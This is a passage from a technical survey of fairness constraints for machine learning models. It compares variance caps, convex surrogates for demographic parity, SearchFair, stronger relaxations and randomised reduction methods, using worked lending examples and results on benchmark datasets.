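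The cap is not a convex constraint. If $S$ and $U$ each have one column with a variance of 1 and $r$ is 0.2, the constraint is $|\alpha| \le |\beta|/2$. The pairs $(\alpha, \beta) = (1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ satisfy it, but their midpoint $(1, 0)$ does not. Komiyama and colleagues handle this by minimising the larger of two functions: the squared error, and the squared error plus $1/r$ times

$$(1-r)\,\text{Var}(S\alpha) - r\,\text{Var}(U\beta),$$

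which is positive when the model violates the cap. The factor $1/r$ is just large enough to cancel the negative term in $\beta$, so both functions are convex. Under certain assumptions, the solution is also optimal for the original problem. The method becomes numerically unstable as $r$ approaches zero, where $1/r$ is undefined.

Scutari and colleagues leave $\beta$ at its ordinary least-squares value and penalise only $\alpha$:

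$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\;\lVert y - S\alpha - U\beta\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert^2.$$

A squared penalty on coefficients is known as a ridge penalty. Because $S$ and $U$ are uncorrelated, the solution splits into two formulas:

$$\hat\beta = (U^\top U)^{-1}U^\top y, \qquad \hat\alpha = (S^\top S + \lambda I)^{-1}S^\top y.$$

If the model with $\lambda = 0$ already meets the cap, the program returns it. Otherwise, it searches for the $\lambda$ at which $\text{Var}(S\hat\alpha) = \frac{r}{1-r}\text{Var}(U\hat\beta)$. A one-dimensional search is enough because the left-hand side falls as $\lambda$ grows. The user sets the level of fairness directly instead of guessing a penalty weight.

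The fixed $\beta$ also makes the model easier to interpret. In the non-convex method, a model can meet the cap by increasing $\beta$, which raises the total variance and so lowers the protected attributes' share of it. In a simulated example, the coefficients of the ordinary features did not change with the ridge penalty, while in the non-convex method they first rose above their least-squares values as $r$ increased, then levelled off and fell.

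Both methods use the protected attribute at prediction time, even when $r$ is zero. The prediction can be written as $X\beta + S(\alpha - B\beta)$, so the model adjusts a person's score according to their group to offset the influence of correlated features. The covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues doesn't require the attribute at prediction time, which may matter where the law forbids decisions based on it.

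Scutari and colleagues compared the methods on Communities and Crime, COMPAS, Law School, German Credit and a survey of young Americans' incomes, using 50 runs of 10-fold cross-validation and values of $r$ from 0 to 0.5. The ridge model and the non-convex model are identical at $r = 0$. For every $r$ above zero, the ridge model had a lower prediction error, although the difference was negligible on Communities and Crime and on German Credit.

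On several datasets, the ridge model also had a lower error on the training data. This should be impossible if the non-convex method finds the true optimum, because the ridge solution satisfies the same cap. Scutari and colleagues attribute the result to violated assumptions. The non-convex method requires that no protected attribute be a linear combination of the others, and on four of the five datasets this was barely true. The ridge penalty still works when the attributes are close to linearly dependent. The comparison therefore shows that the ridge method is more robust numerically, but not that its objective is better.

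They also found a flaw in the original experiments of Komiyama and colleagues, who computed the residuals $U$ with a regularised regression. Regularisation leaves some correlation between $U$ and the protected attributes, so the measured share of variance is wrong. In the simulated example, the discrepancy was 3% to 5% for caps of 0.01 and 0.02, and up to 16% for a cap of 0.10.

The covariance constraint did much worse than both methods at $r = 0$, where it returned a constant prediction. Scutari and colleagues explain that the constraint removes every feature that correlates with a protected attribute. This is doubtful because the constraint applies to the weighted sum of the features, not to each one separately. The change of features by Donini and colleagues shows that one equation removes only one feature. Scutari and colleagues' version of Communities and Crime has 101 features and two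 protected attributes, so 99 dimensions should remain, and the constant prediction is more likely due to the implementation than to the constraint.

For yes/no outcomes and counts, Scutari and colleagues replace variance with deviance, a likelihood-based measure of poor fit, and cap the share of the improvement in fit that comes from the protected attributes. In logistic regression, the ridge version had higher F1 scores than the covariance constraint on Adult and COMPAS when $r$ was at most 0.05. Above 0.1, neither constraint had any effect and the models performed equally well. On the bank marketing data, which has only one protected attribute, the two methods were equivalent except at $r = 0$. This fits the main difference between them. The ridge penalty limits the joint influence of all protected attributes, while the covariance constraint limits each one separately.

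*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) extends the variance cap to models with very many features. According to *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML* (2022), removing all correlation with the protected attribute achieves fairness but significantly reduces predictive power. This is a reason to choose an $r$ above zero.

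## Where convex approximations of fairness fail

The earlier model predicts 0.5 and 0.7 for the two people in group 1 and 0.6 for both people in group 2. Both groups average 0.6, so the model satisfies any limit on the gap between the averages. But a bank that approves scores above 0.65 approves half of group 1 and nobody in group 2. With a cut-off of 0.55, it approves half of group 1 and everybody in group 2. No cut-off between 0.5 and 0.7 approves equal shares of the two groups.

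*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls the difference between the true disparity and the surrogate's value the surrogate-fairness gap. In this example the surrogate is zero, so the gap is the entire true disparity, 50 percentage points. The training problem limits the surrogate but not this gap.

### Satisfying the constraint without being fair

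Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, examined the linear constraints of Zafar and colleagues and of Donini and colleagues. Both have the form

$$\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n C_i\,f(x_i)\Big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $C_i$ is positive in one group and negative in the other, and all the $C_i$ add up to zero. Adding a constant to every score therefore leaves the sum unchanged. A developer can move the model's intercept, and with it the set of people the bank approves, without any effect on the constraint. The two cut-offs in the opening example differ in just this way.

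Lohaus and colleagues demonstrated the problem on 600 artificial points with two features. They compared the true disparity with each surrogate's value for every slope and intercept of a straight decision boundary. The boundaries that were fair according to the surrogates differed from those that were actually fair.

They also tested the convex-concave surrogate that Zafar and co-authors use for error rates. It replaces the approval count with $\min(0, f(x))$, so all approved people count equally, but rejected people still count by their distance from the cut-off. Suppose the two members of group 1 score −2 and 1, and both members of group 2 score −1. The surrogate averages −1 in each group, but the model approves half of group 1 and nobody in group 2. On the artificial data, this surrogate was closer to the true disparity than the linear one. However, it makes the training problem non-convex,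 so a solver may stop at a poor local optimum.

Extreme scores widen the gap further. If nine people in a group score −1 and one scores 9, the average is 0 and the model approves 10% of them. If half of another group scores −1 and half scores 1, the average is also 0, but the model approves 50%. Yao and colleagues found that 7.61% of the scores from logistic regression models were outliers on Adult, 5.12% on COMPAS and 0.82% on the bank marketing data. Almost all of these outliers belonged to people with a positive prediction.

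A flexible model can exploit this weakness by changing a few scores a lot. Lohaus and colleagues trained Gaussian kernel models on 1,000 Adult records with different regularisation strengths and tolerances. With weak regularisation, tightening the tolerance had no effect on the true disparity. It reduced the disparity only when strong regularisation kept the model simple.

### Bounds on the true disparity

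*Fairness-aware Classification* tries to turn a surrogate into a guarantee. It starts by writing the gap in selection rates between groups $a$ and $b$ as

$$D(h) = P[h(X) > 0 \mid A = a] + P[h(X) < 0 \mid A = b] - 1,$$

where $h$ is the score relative to the cut-off. Replacing both counts with a convex function $\kappa$ gives an upper surrogate $D_\kappa$, and replacing them with a concave function $\delta$ gives a lower surrogate $D_\delta$. The experiments use the hinge functions $\kappa(s) = \max(0, 1+s)$ and $\delta(s) = \min(1, s)$. Limiting $D_\kappa$ from above and $D_\delta$ from below keeps the training problem convex.

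The bounds also depend on $D_{\max}$, the largest disparity that any classifier could have with the available features. The classifier that reaches it approves everyone whose features make membership of group $a$ more likely than average. For the hinge functions, the general result simplifies to

$$D_\delta(h) + (1 - D_{\max}) \;\le\; D(h) \;\le\; D_\kappa(h) - (1 - D_{\max}).$$

The two limits are always far apart. For any score $s$, the difference $\kappa(s) - \delta(s)$ is at least 1, so $D_\kappa(h) - D_\delta(h)$ is at least 2 for every model. The upper limit exceeds the lower one by at least $2D_{\max}$, which is the full width of the range of possible disparities. If a user requires the disparity to lie between $-c$ and $c$, the refined constraints have no solution unless $c$ is at least $D_{\max}$, in which case every classifier meets the requirement. $D_{\max}$ is 0.967 on Adult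 and 0.516 on the Dutch census.

Lohaus and colleagues ran into this problem on their artificial data. With the extremes computed for linear classifiers, no model satisfied the constraints when the two tolerances were equal and no greater than 1.13, even though a disparity cannot exceed 1.

The bounds have two narrower uses. First, they can sometimes guarantee a limit in one direction. On the Dutch census, keeping $D_\kappa$ below 0.534 guarantees that the model favours group $a$ by at most 5 percentage points, but the model can still favour group $b$ by any amount. Second, they can show that a dataset needs no constraint. If 51 of 100 male and 48 of 100 female applicants have high grades, no rule based only on high or low grades can produce a gap above 3 points. Shuffling sex in a simplified version of Adult reduced $D_{\max}$ to 0.046, below the common threshold of 0.05.

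In experiments on Adult and the Dutch census, the hinge constraints still reached smaller disparities than both of Zafar and colleagues' methods. The experiments varied the limits and measured the resulting disparity, so they support using the hinge functions to adjust a model but are not evidence that a user can rely on the bounds.

### SearchFair

Lohaus and colleagues' own method, SearchFair, uses a surrogate to change the model but the true count to decide when to stop. For a given penalty weight $\lambda$, it solves

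$$\min_f\;\text{loss}(f) + \lambda R(f) + \beta\,\Omega(f),$$

where $R$ is a convex approximation of the signed disparity and $\beta\,\Omega$ is a regularisation term. Because $R$ has no absolute value, a large enough $\lambda$ can push the model past equality until it favours the other group.

Suppose the true gap is 0.20 in favour of group $a$ at $\lambda = 0$ and 0.10 in favour of group $b$ at $\lambda = 1$. SearchFair tries $\lambda = 0.5$, measures the true gap, keeps the half of the interval whose ends favour different groups, and repeats. The experiments use ten halvings, which locate $\lambda$ to within about 0.001. $R$ is the hinge surrogate $D_\kappa$ if the unconstrained model favours group $a$, and $-D_\delta$ otherwise.

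The guarantee depends on continuity. Lohaus and colleagues prove that the population disparity changes continuously with $\lambda$ if the objective is strongly convex, the surrogate is bounded, the data have a probability density and almost nobody scores exactly at the cut-off. If the disparity is positive at one end of a range of $\lambda$ and negative at the other, it must therefore be zero somewhere in between, and that $\lambda$ gives exact parity. If the disparity has the same sign at both ends, the user has to try a wider range or another surrogate.

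SearchFair measures disparity on a sample, so its model is fair only up to sampling error. The theorem does not bound the loss of accuracy, and the model with zero disparity may make nearly the same decision for everybody.

### Measured disparities

Lohaus and colleagues compared SearchFair with the linear constraints and a non-convex method by Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan on six datasets, repeating each experiment ten times. No model used the protected attribute as an input, and the constrained methods had a tolerance of zero. The clearest results come from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs. The task was to use 38 other descriptions of each image to predict whether the person is smiling, with equal rates of positive predictions for men and women.

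| Method | Linear: true gap | Linear: gap in average scores | Linear: error | Gaussian: true gap | Gaussian: gap in average scores | Gaussian: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.25 | 0.51 | 16% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 15% |
| Zafar's constraint | 0.21 | 0.02 | 16% | 0.17 | 0.02 | 15% |
| Donini's constraint | 0.22 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.17 | 0.03 | 15% |
| Cotter's method | 0.05 | 0.43 | 18% | 0.01 | 0.42 | 18% |
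| SearchFair | 0.02 | 0.42 | 19% | 0.01 | 0.38 | 17% |

With a linear kernel, the linear constraints cut the gap in average scores, which they target, from 0.51 to 0.02, but the gap in positive predictions fell only from 0.25 to 0.21 or 0.22. SearchFair nearly eliminated the gap in positive predictions but left a gap of 0.42 in average scores, so a constraint on average scores would have ruled out its model. Similarly, the linear constraints reduced the equal opportunity gap only from 0.26 to 0.22, while SearchFair reduced it to 0.01 with an error one point higher than the unconstrained model's.

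On the Dutch census, the linear constraints worked well with a linear kernel but not with a Gaussian one. On Adult, every method that reached parity predicted nearly the same label for everyone, and only SearchFair and Cotter's method were reliably fair with both kernels. Lohaus and colleagues report the same overall trend on COMPAS, Communities and Crime, and German Credit.

The comparison put the linear constraints at somewhat of a disadvantage because Lohaus and colleagues chose the regularisation and kernel width by accuracy alone. When they also considered fairness in choosing these settings, the linear constraints tended to produce fairer models, though SearchFair remained competitive. They object that this makes it unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings is responsible for the fairness. A bank may not care which, but it would still have to measure the true disparity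 to choose the settings.

### Poor measures and useful penalties

A surrogate that measures disparity badly can still be a useful penalty. Song and colleagues study when minimising a loss plus a signed fairness term gives the best decisions for the corresponding objective with true counts. For demographic parity, the main new requirement is that, at the cut-off, the difference between the loss's slopes for positive and negative labels equals the difference between the fairness term's slopes for the two groups.

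Logistic loss has slopes of −1/2 and 1/2 at a score of zero, a difference of 1. A fairness term that is linear in the score meets the requirement if its slopes also differ by 1 between groups. The slopes of hinge loss are −1 and 1, a difference of 2, so combining it with the same fairness term gives decisions suited to half the intended penalty weight. A search over $\lambda$ would correct this error.

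Song and colleagues also prove a calibration inequality, which limits how far a model's decisions can be from optimal, given how far its surrogate objective is from the minimum. Both results assume that the model can be any function of the features and that the penalty weight is small enough for the objective to have a minimum. Because both concern the combined objective of error and disparity, the bank can't use them to find the weight that produces a disparity of 5 percentage points, and it still has to count approvals.

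### When equal averages are enough

Matching averages does work when one group's score distribution is a shifted copy of the other's. Equal averages then make the two distributions identical, so parity holds at every cut-off. For a linear model, this happens with any weights if the features are normally distributed in each group with the same covariance matrix.

Two groups with the same average score can have different approval rates if their scores have different spreads. For example, if scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 in both groups, but with a standard deviation of 1 in group $a$ and 2 in group $b$, a cut-off of 1 approves 16% of group $a$ and 31% of group $b$.

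A developer can compare the shapes of the groups' score distributions before choosing a method. They can train an ordinary model, subtract each group's average from its scores and compare the two cumulative distributions on held-out data. A small Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between these centred distributions suggests that matching averages will be enough. Training with the constraint may change the shapes, so the developer should measure the true disparity again afterwards.

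This direct measurement also makes Donini and colleagues' theoretical bound unnecessary. Lohaus and colleagues point out that a developer can check the bound's condition only after training a model, and by then could just as easily compute the true disparity.

### Bounded surrogates

A closer approximation has to stop extreme scores from dominating the average. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) argues that a limit on covariance cannot usefully bound the true disparity, because the scores have no upper or lower limit. It replaces the score with a smooth, bounded function and imposes the result as a hard constraint, so the problem is no longer convex.

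*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) uses $\tanh(c\max(0, f(x)))$. With $c = 5$, rejected people count as 0, a score of 0.1 counts as 0.46, and scores of 1 and 10 both count as almost exactly 1. A larger $c$ brings the function closer to the true count but makes it flat almost everywhere, so the optimiser gets less gradient information. The method works with any model trained by gradient steps, including neural networks. Troxell and colleagues note that some earlier approximations do not apply to neural networks.

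Yao and colleagues use a sigmoid, $\sigma(wf(x))$, whose steepness $w$ the user can adjust. If every person's score is far enough from the cut-off that the sigmoid is within $\gamma$ of 0 or 1, a limit of $\varepsilon$ on the surrogate also limits the true disparity. They state this limit as $\varepsilon/2 + \gamma$, which cannot be right in general. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the surrogate becomes the true count, and its limit is $\varepsilon$. A direct calculation gives

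$$|D| \le \frac{\varepsilon + \gamma}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the true disparity is at most 0.074. This guarantee is weaker when people are close to the cut-off, especially if they belong to a small group.

In tests on Adult, COMPAS and the bank marketing data, the adjustable sigmoid gave lower disparity than the linear and hinge surrogates, and its results varied less between runs. Yao and colleagues also tried rescaling one group's surrogate between rounds of training so that the surrogate matched the count for the current model. This made the unbounded surrogates fairer but sometimes made the bounded ones less fair.

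### A stronger convex relaxation

Deza and colleagues keep a convex problem but derive it from the exact count. They give each person $i$ and threshold $b_j$ a variable $z_{ij}$ that is 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. For a linear model with weights $w$, the constraints

$$w^\top x_i - b_j \le M z_{ij}, \qquad w^\top x_i - b_j \ge -M(1 - z_{ij}), \qquad z_{ij} \in \{0,1\}$$

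enforce this link, where $M$ is a number larger than any possible distance from a threshold. Selection rates are then averages of the $z_{ij}$, and the objective is the prediction loss plus a penalty on the largest gap over all thresholds. A mixed-integer solver can in principle find the exact optimum by splitting the problem into cases and ruling out those that cannot contain it.

The usual way to make such a problem convex is to let each $z_{ij}$ take any value between 0 and 1, but here this removes the fairness penalty. With a large $M$, setting every $z_{ij}$ to 1/2 is allowed for any model and gives all groups the same apparent selection rate, so the solution is ordinary regression. Deza and colleagues show that the linear and hinge surrogates closely resemble this weak relaxation, with $M$ reduced and used as a tuning parameter.

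The stronger relaxation adds a loss for fractional values of $z_{ij}$. It treats $z_{ij} = 1/2$ as meaning that half of the person's prediction lies below the threshold and half lies above it. Suppose a person's label and prediction are both 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5. The upper half must be at least 0.5, so the lower half can be at most 0.1 if they are to average 0.3. Each half then has a squared error of at least 0.04, so the person's average error is also at least 0.04, whereas $z_{ij} = 0$ would give no error. The relaxation can still understate disparity, but doing so increases the prediction loss.

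For a penalty on disparity in one direction, this relaxation is exact if there is only one person or one feature. Otherwise, it gives an approximate model that Deza and colleagues can improve by coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time. Disparity changes only when someone crosses a threshold, so the algorithm only has to test the weight values at which this happens and the value that minimises the prediction loss.

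On artificial datasets of 15 to 100 people, the lower bound from the weak relaxation was on average 76.9% below the best known objective value, compared with 16.9% for the strong relaxation. The tighter bound made exact optimisation faster, but problems with more than 100 people and 41 thresholds remained very hard to solve.

The relaxation alone was much faster than the regression reduction of Agarwal and colleagues:

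| Dataset | Reduction | Strong relaxation | With coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 191 s | 4.9 s | – |
| Law School, 2,000 records | 136 s | 3.9 s | 45 s |
| Law School, full | 1,417 s | 56 s | 628 s |

Its trade-offs between accuracy and fairness were at least competitive with the reduction's. The improvement was largest on Communities and Crime and smaller on Law School. However strict the tolerance, the relaxation could not reduce disparity below a certain level, which was about 0.07 on the artificial data. Coordinate descent reached lower disparities but took longer to train.

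Deza and colleagues also found that a better approximation of the count can generalise worse. With a single cut-off at zero, scores of 0.01 and 3 both count as approvals, so a model can satisfy the constraint by moving many people's scores just across the cut-off. A small change in the features reverses these decisions, so a model that looks fair on the training data may be unfair to new applicants. The linear and hinge surrogates partly avoid this problem because they give more weight to scores further from the cut-off.

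Their remedy is to require parity at extra thresholds on both sides of the real one, which discourages solutions that crowd scores around it. They tested this with logistic regression on 1,000 CelebA records, using half for training. With only one threshold, a solver could find the exact optimum within minutes, and that model had the best trade-off on the training data. On new data, the strong relaxation with 15 thresholds did about as well as the exact model or slightly better, and it reached lower disparities than the linear and hinge surrogates could.

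## Fixed penalty weights, searched multipliers and randomised predictions

Reductions and convex penalties both minimise loss plus a weight times disparity. A penalty method fixes the weight in advance while a reduction searches for it, but a developer could remove this difference by trying several weights. More importantly, a penalty method returns one model, while a reduction returns a probability distribution over models. Without convexity, the distribution can reach trade-offs between loss and disparity that a penalty method cannot reach with any weight.

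### Weights and limits in a convex problem

Let $v(\varepsilon)$ be the lowest loss of any model whose disparity is at most $\varepsilon$. In a convex problem, $v$ is convex. For example, averaging the best models at tolerances of 0.02 and 0.10 gives a model whose disparity is at most 0.06 and whose loss is at most the average of their losses.

At any point inside its range, a convex curve has a straight line that touches it there and never rises above it. If this line has slope $-\lambda$ at $\varepsilon$, every model $f$ with disparity $d$ satisfies

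$$\text{loss}(f) \;\ge\; v(d) \;\ge\; v(\varepsilon) - \lambda(d - \varepsilon), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{loss}(f) + \lambda d \;\ge\; v(\varepsilon) + \lambda\varepsilon.$$

The best model at tolerance $\varepsilon$ attains this lower bound, so it also minimises the penalised objective with weight $\lambda$. Every tolerance therefore has a corresponding weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as the tolerance tightens. If tightening the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the loss by 0.003, the weight is about 0.3.

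Even without convexity, a model that minimises loss plus a positive weight times disparity is on the accuracy-fairness frontier, because any model that improved loss or disparity without worsening the other would have a lower objective. Convexity guarantees that varying the weight reaches the whole frontier.

A bank cannot work out from this which weight to use, because the right value depends on the data, the model class and the scale of the loss. The same weight can leave a large gap on one dataset and almost none on another.

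### The shape of the penalty

The argument needs a line with a finite slope, which may not exist when the tolerance is zero. Suppose the training loss is $(g-1)^2$, where $g$ is the gap between two groups, so that training without a penalty leaves a gap of 1. Adding a squared penalty $wg^2$ gives a gap of $1/(1+w)$, which is not zero for any finite $w$. Adding $w|g|$ instead gives a gap of $1 - w/2$ until $w = 2$, and a gap of zero from then on.

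| Weight $w$ | Gap with $wg^2$ | Gap with $w\lvert g\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0 |

When the gap is near zero, widening it still lowers the loss by about 2 per unit. The squared penalty adds $2wg$ per unit, which shrinks to zero with the gap, whereas the absolute penalty adds $w$ per unit at every gap. Both penalties give the same models at different weights. For example, a weight of 9 on the squared gap and a weight of 1.8 on the absolute gap both leave a gap of 0.10. In this example, therefore, no finite weight on the squared gap enforces the exact equation that Donini and colleagues impose on group averages.

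*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of this for lending. In its model, a bank knows the distribution of credit scores in each group and chooses an approval probability for every score. The bank maximises profit minus a weight times a convex function of the difference in approval rates. As the weight grows, the difference shrinks from its profit-maximising value towards zero without ever widening. If the penalty is the absolute difference, some finite weight gives exact parity.

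Exact parity may not be the right target, though. Liu and colleagues study how loans affect borrowers' later credit scores and show that equal approval rates can lower a disadvantaged group's average score. If repayment adds 50 points and default removes 100, a loan to anyone with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying lowers their expected score. A bank that wants to avoid lowering scores might choose a penalty weight that leaves some disparity in approval rates.

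### Models that no weight selects

Suppose a bank can choose among only three classifiers, with these errors and disparities:

| Classifier | Error | Disparity | Objective at weight 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.16** | **0.20** | 0.24 |
| Middle | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Equal | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | **0.20** | **0.20** |

The middle classifier is the best single choice at a tolerance of 0.10, but it is not the best choice at any penalty weight on disparity. It beats the accurate classifier only at weights above 0.6 and the equal classifier only at weights below 0.4. As the weight passes 0.5, the best choice under the penalty switches from the accurate classifier, with a disparity of 0.20, to the equal classifier, with a disparity of zero.

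Changing the penalty's shape can make the middle classifier optimal. With a weight of 3 on the *squared* disparity, for example, the objectives are 0.22, 0.19 and 0.20. A convex surrogate avoids the jumps by making every level of the surrogate reachable, but the true disparity may then be far from the surrogate's value.

Reductions solve the problem by mixing classifiers. If the bank tosses a fair coin for each applicant to choose between the accurate and equal classifiers, its expected error is 0.15 and its disparity is 0.10. This is better than the middle classifier, which is no longer on the frontier once the bank allows mixtures. Disparities average when they run in the same direction or when one of them is zero, as here. If they run in opposite directions, they cancel. For example, an even mixture of a model that favours group $a$ by 0.20 and one that favours group $b$ by 0.20 has no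 disparity.

Mixtures also restore the link between disparity limits and multipliers. For any nonnegative multiplier $\lambda$, the smallest value of error $+\,\lambda(\text{disparity} - 0.10)$ is a lower bound on the error of every classifier within the tolerance. The highest such bound is 0.15, at $\lambda = 0.5$. The best single classifier within the tolerance has an error of 0.16, which leaves a *duality gap* of 0.01 that no choice of $\lambda$ can remove. The mixture has an error of exactly 0.15, so it has no gap.

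This is why the search of Agarwal and colleagues returns a distribution over classifiers. When the multiplier is below 0.5, the oracle returns the accurate classifier, which violates the tolerance, so the search raises the multiplier. When the multiplier is above 0.5, the oracle returns the equal classifier, whose disparity is below the tolerance, so the search lowers it. No single oracle call returns the even mixture, but the average over many rounds approaches it.

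The final mixture can contain just a few models. A linear programme has an optimal solution with at most one more model than there are independent binding constraints, so two models are enough for demographic parity with two groups. The plain average over all rounds may contain many more.

The cap $B$ on the multipliers plays the same role as the weight on an absolute penalty. In this example, any cap above 0.5 enforces the tolerance at an exact equilibrium. With a cap of 0.3, the bank would keep the accurate classifier and its disparity of 0.20.

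### Grid search as the deterministic alternative

Agarwal and colleagues accept that a single model is sometimes preferable, even if it is less accurate or slightly violates the constraints. For these cases they propose a grid search that trains one model for each set of multipliers and lets the user choose among them.

For demographic parity with two groups, the grid needs only one dimension. The two groups' adjustments to the cost of approval satisfy $p_a\delta_a + p_b\delta_b = 0$, so choosing one fixes the other. With four groups, one such equation links four adjustments, which leaves three dimensions. Equalized odds has a separate equation for each label, so it needs two dimensions for two groups and six for four groups.

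With 20 values per dimension, these grids require 20 oracle calls for parity with two groups, 8,000 for parity with four groups and 64 million for equalized odds with four groups. The exponentiated-gradient search avoids this growth because it follows one path through the multipliers.

In the one-dimensional case, grid search is itself a fixed-weight method. Substituting the adjustments into the total cost gives, up to a constant,

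$$\widehat{\text{err}}(h) + p_a\delta_a\,\big(\hat\mu_a(h) - \hat\mu_b(h)\big),$$

which is the error plus a fixed weight on the signed gap in selection rates. With the earlier adjustment of 0.08 for a group that supplies 60% of the data, the weight is 0.048. The method differs from the convex ones only in that it counts approvals instead of using a surrogate.

In the three-classifier example, grid search with an exact oracle would therefore return the accurate or the equal classifier, but never the middle one. This fits the 2018 experiments, in which grid search sometimes missed the lowest disparities on the training data, although it almost matched the full search on the test data. The difference was probably small partly because a large model class offers many models close together on the frontier.

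The inexact oracle may also help because the coefficients of weighted logistic regression change gradually with the weights, so it can return models that an exact minimiser of classification error would skip. SearchFair, the bisection method of Lohaus and colleagues, depends on this kind of continuity to find a single fair model.

### Objections to random decisions

The most serious objection to a randomised predictor is that it can approve one applicant and refuse another with an identical file. Defenders can reply that both had the same chance of approval, and that an ordinary cut-off also separates people who hardly differ. But a cut-off gives identical files identical results, and a refused applicant can learn which score would have been enough. After a random draw, the bank can only tell a refused applicant that another model would have approved them.

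How much this matters depends on how many people the draw affects and who they are. The draw affects only applicants on whom the mixture's models disagree. Two yes/no classifiers disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so the accurate and equal classifiers, with errors of 10% and 20%, disagree on between 10% and 30% of applicants. The remaining applicants, at least 70%, get the same decision whichever model is drawn.

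The case for randomising is strongest when the bank cannot tell the affected applicants apart. Liu and colleagues prove that a bank maximises profit under demographic parity by approving everybody above a group's cut-off score, refusing everybody below it and randomising only at the cut-off. Suppose 30% of a group scores above 650, 20% scores exactly 650, and parity requires an approval rate of 40%. The bank then approves half of those at 650, chosen at random. With finer scores, fewer people share the cut-off score, so fewer decisions are random.

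This result assumes that the bank may use a separate cut-off for each group and that profit rises with the score. A reduction's mixture does not have this structure. The search may add to it a model trained with very high multipliers that approves nearly everybody in one group, and another that approves very few. The random draw could then refuse an applicant with excellent prospects and approve a much riskier one. A bank should check whether the mixture's approval probabilities rise with the chance of repayment before it accepts the random draw as a tie-breaker.

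Random decisions are also unstable, which can undo the fairness constraint. Suppose a bank picks one of two models with equal probability for each application. Both models approve the same half of group $a$, but one approves everybody in group $b$ and the other approves nobody in it. Each group has an approval rate of 50%. If refused applicants can apply again, 87.5% of group $b$ will have a loan after three attempts, compared with 50% of group $a$.

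The bank can solve the problem of repeated applications by computing each person's random number from a permanent identifier. The same person then always gets the same model, and an auditor can reproduce the decision. In a large population, the group rates stay close to those of the mixture as long as the identifiers are unrelated to group membership and risk. Two people with identical files may still get different decisions.

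The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues may also need randomisation to reach equalized odds. How much avoiding randomisation raises the error varies from case to case. In the three-classifier example, a bank that insists on a single model within the tolerance has an error of 0.16 instead of 0.15, which many institutions would accept for decisions they can explain.

### Choosing one model from the mixture

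A bank that has run the search could keep only the model with the highest probability, but it would lose the fairness guarantee, which applies to the mixture as a whole. At the equilibrium, every model in the mixture is a best reply to the final multipliers, but the models may have very different disparities. In the example, the two models have disparities of 0.20 and zero.

A weighted majority vote may not be a compromise between the models. With two models weighted 60% and 40%, the vote always matches the heavier model's prediction. With more models, the vote is a new classifier whose disparity can be higher or lower than the randomised mixture's.

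A safer approach is to treat all the models from the search as candidates, measure their errors and disparities on held-out data, and keep the most accurate one within the tolerance. This takes little extra work because the models already exist. The bank should then check the chosen model on another sample, since the best of 50 candidates tends to look fairer on the data used to choose it than it really is. If no candidate is close to the tolerance, the bank can train more models with multipliers near the final values or fall back on the mixture.

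### The loss of ranking quality

Many lenders need to rank applicants as well as approve or refuse them. A common measure of ranking quality is the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) found that the exponentiated-gradient reduction sharply lowered the AUC.

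They applied the reduction to XGBoost, a popular implementation of boosted trees, on 12 tasks from datasets including Adult, COMPAS and CelebA. They tested 11 tolerances from 0.01 to 0.90 for each of three fairness definitions and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| XGBoost model | Accuracy | AUC | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.100 |
| Demographic parity, tolerance 0.01 | 0.778 | 0.695 | 0.068 |
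| Demographic parity, tolerance 0.90 | 0.777 | 0.695 | 0.066 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the AUC fell by about 0.11. The results for equalized odds and equal opportunity were similar, with AUCs between 0.698 and 0.704. Kenfack and colleagues attribute the lower AUCs to the randomised ensembles, which they say sacrifice calibrated scores to satisfy the constraint.

Randomisation is probably only part of the explanation. The classification reduction constrains yes/no decisions, and its standard output is a decision drawn from the mixture. Yes/no outputs produce many ties, even when they come from a single deterministic model, and their AUC is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The bank in the original lending example approves 76 of 100 repayers and 24 of 100 defaulters, so its decisions have an AUC of 0.76 however well its underlying scores rank people. A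 fairer test would compare the mixture's decisions with ordinary XGBoost's decisions, or its average scores with XGBoost's scores.

The results at a tolerance of 0.90 also look odd. The unconstrained model, with a gap of 0.100, easily satisfies that limit, so the search should have returned it in the first round. Instead the gap was 0.066, about the same as with the strictest tolerance. This suggests that the setting varied in the experiment did not control the permitted disparity. Fairlearn's `eps` would produce this pattern, because it sets only the cap on the multipliers and leaves the constraint at its default. The experiment gives good evidence that the reduction's usual output ranks people poorly, but it does not show how ranking quality changes as the fairness constraint tightens.

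A bank can recover much of the ranking by averaging the models' scores, weighted by each model's probability in the mixture. The guarantee does not cover these averages, so the bank would have to measure disparity again at each cut-off it plans to use. If the score itself must satisfy parity, the regression reduction is more suitable.

### Reductions run as regularisers

The full search takes a lot of computation and storage for neural networks, because every oracle call trains a network from scratch and the bank has to store all the networks in the final mixture. Some studies therefore turn the reduction into a penalty but still call it a reduction.

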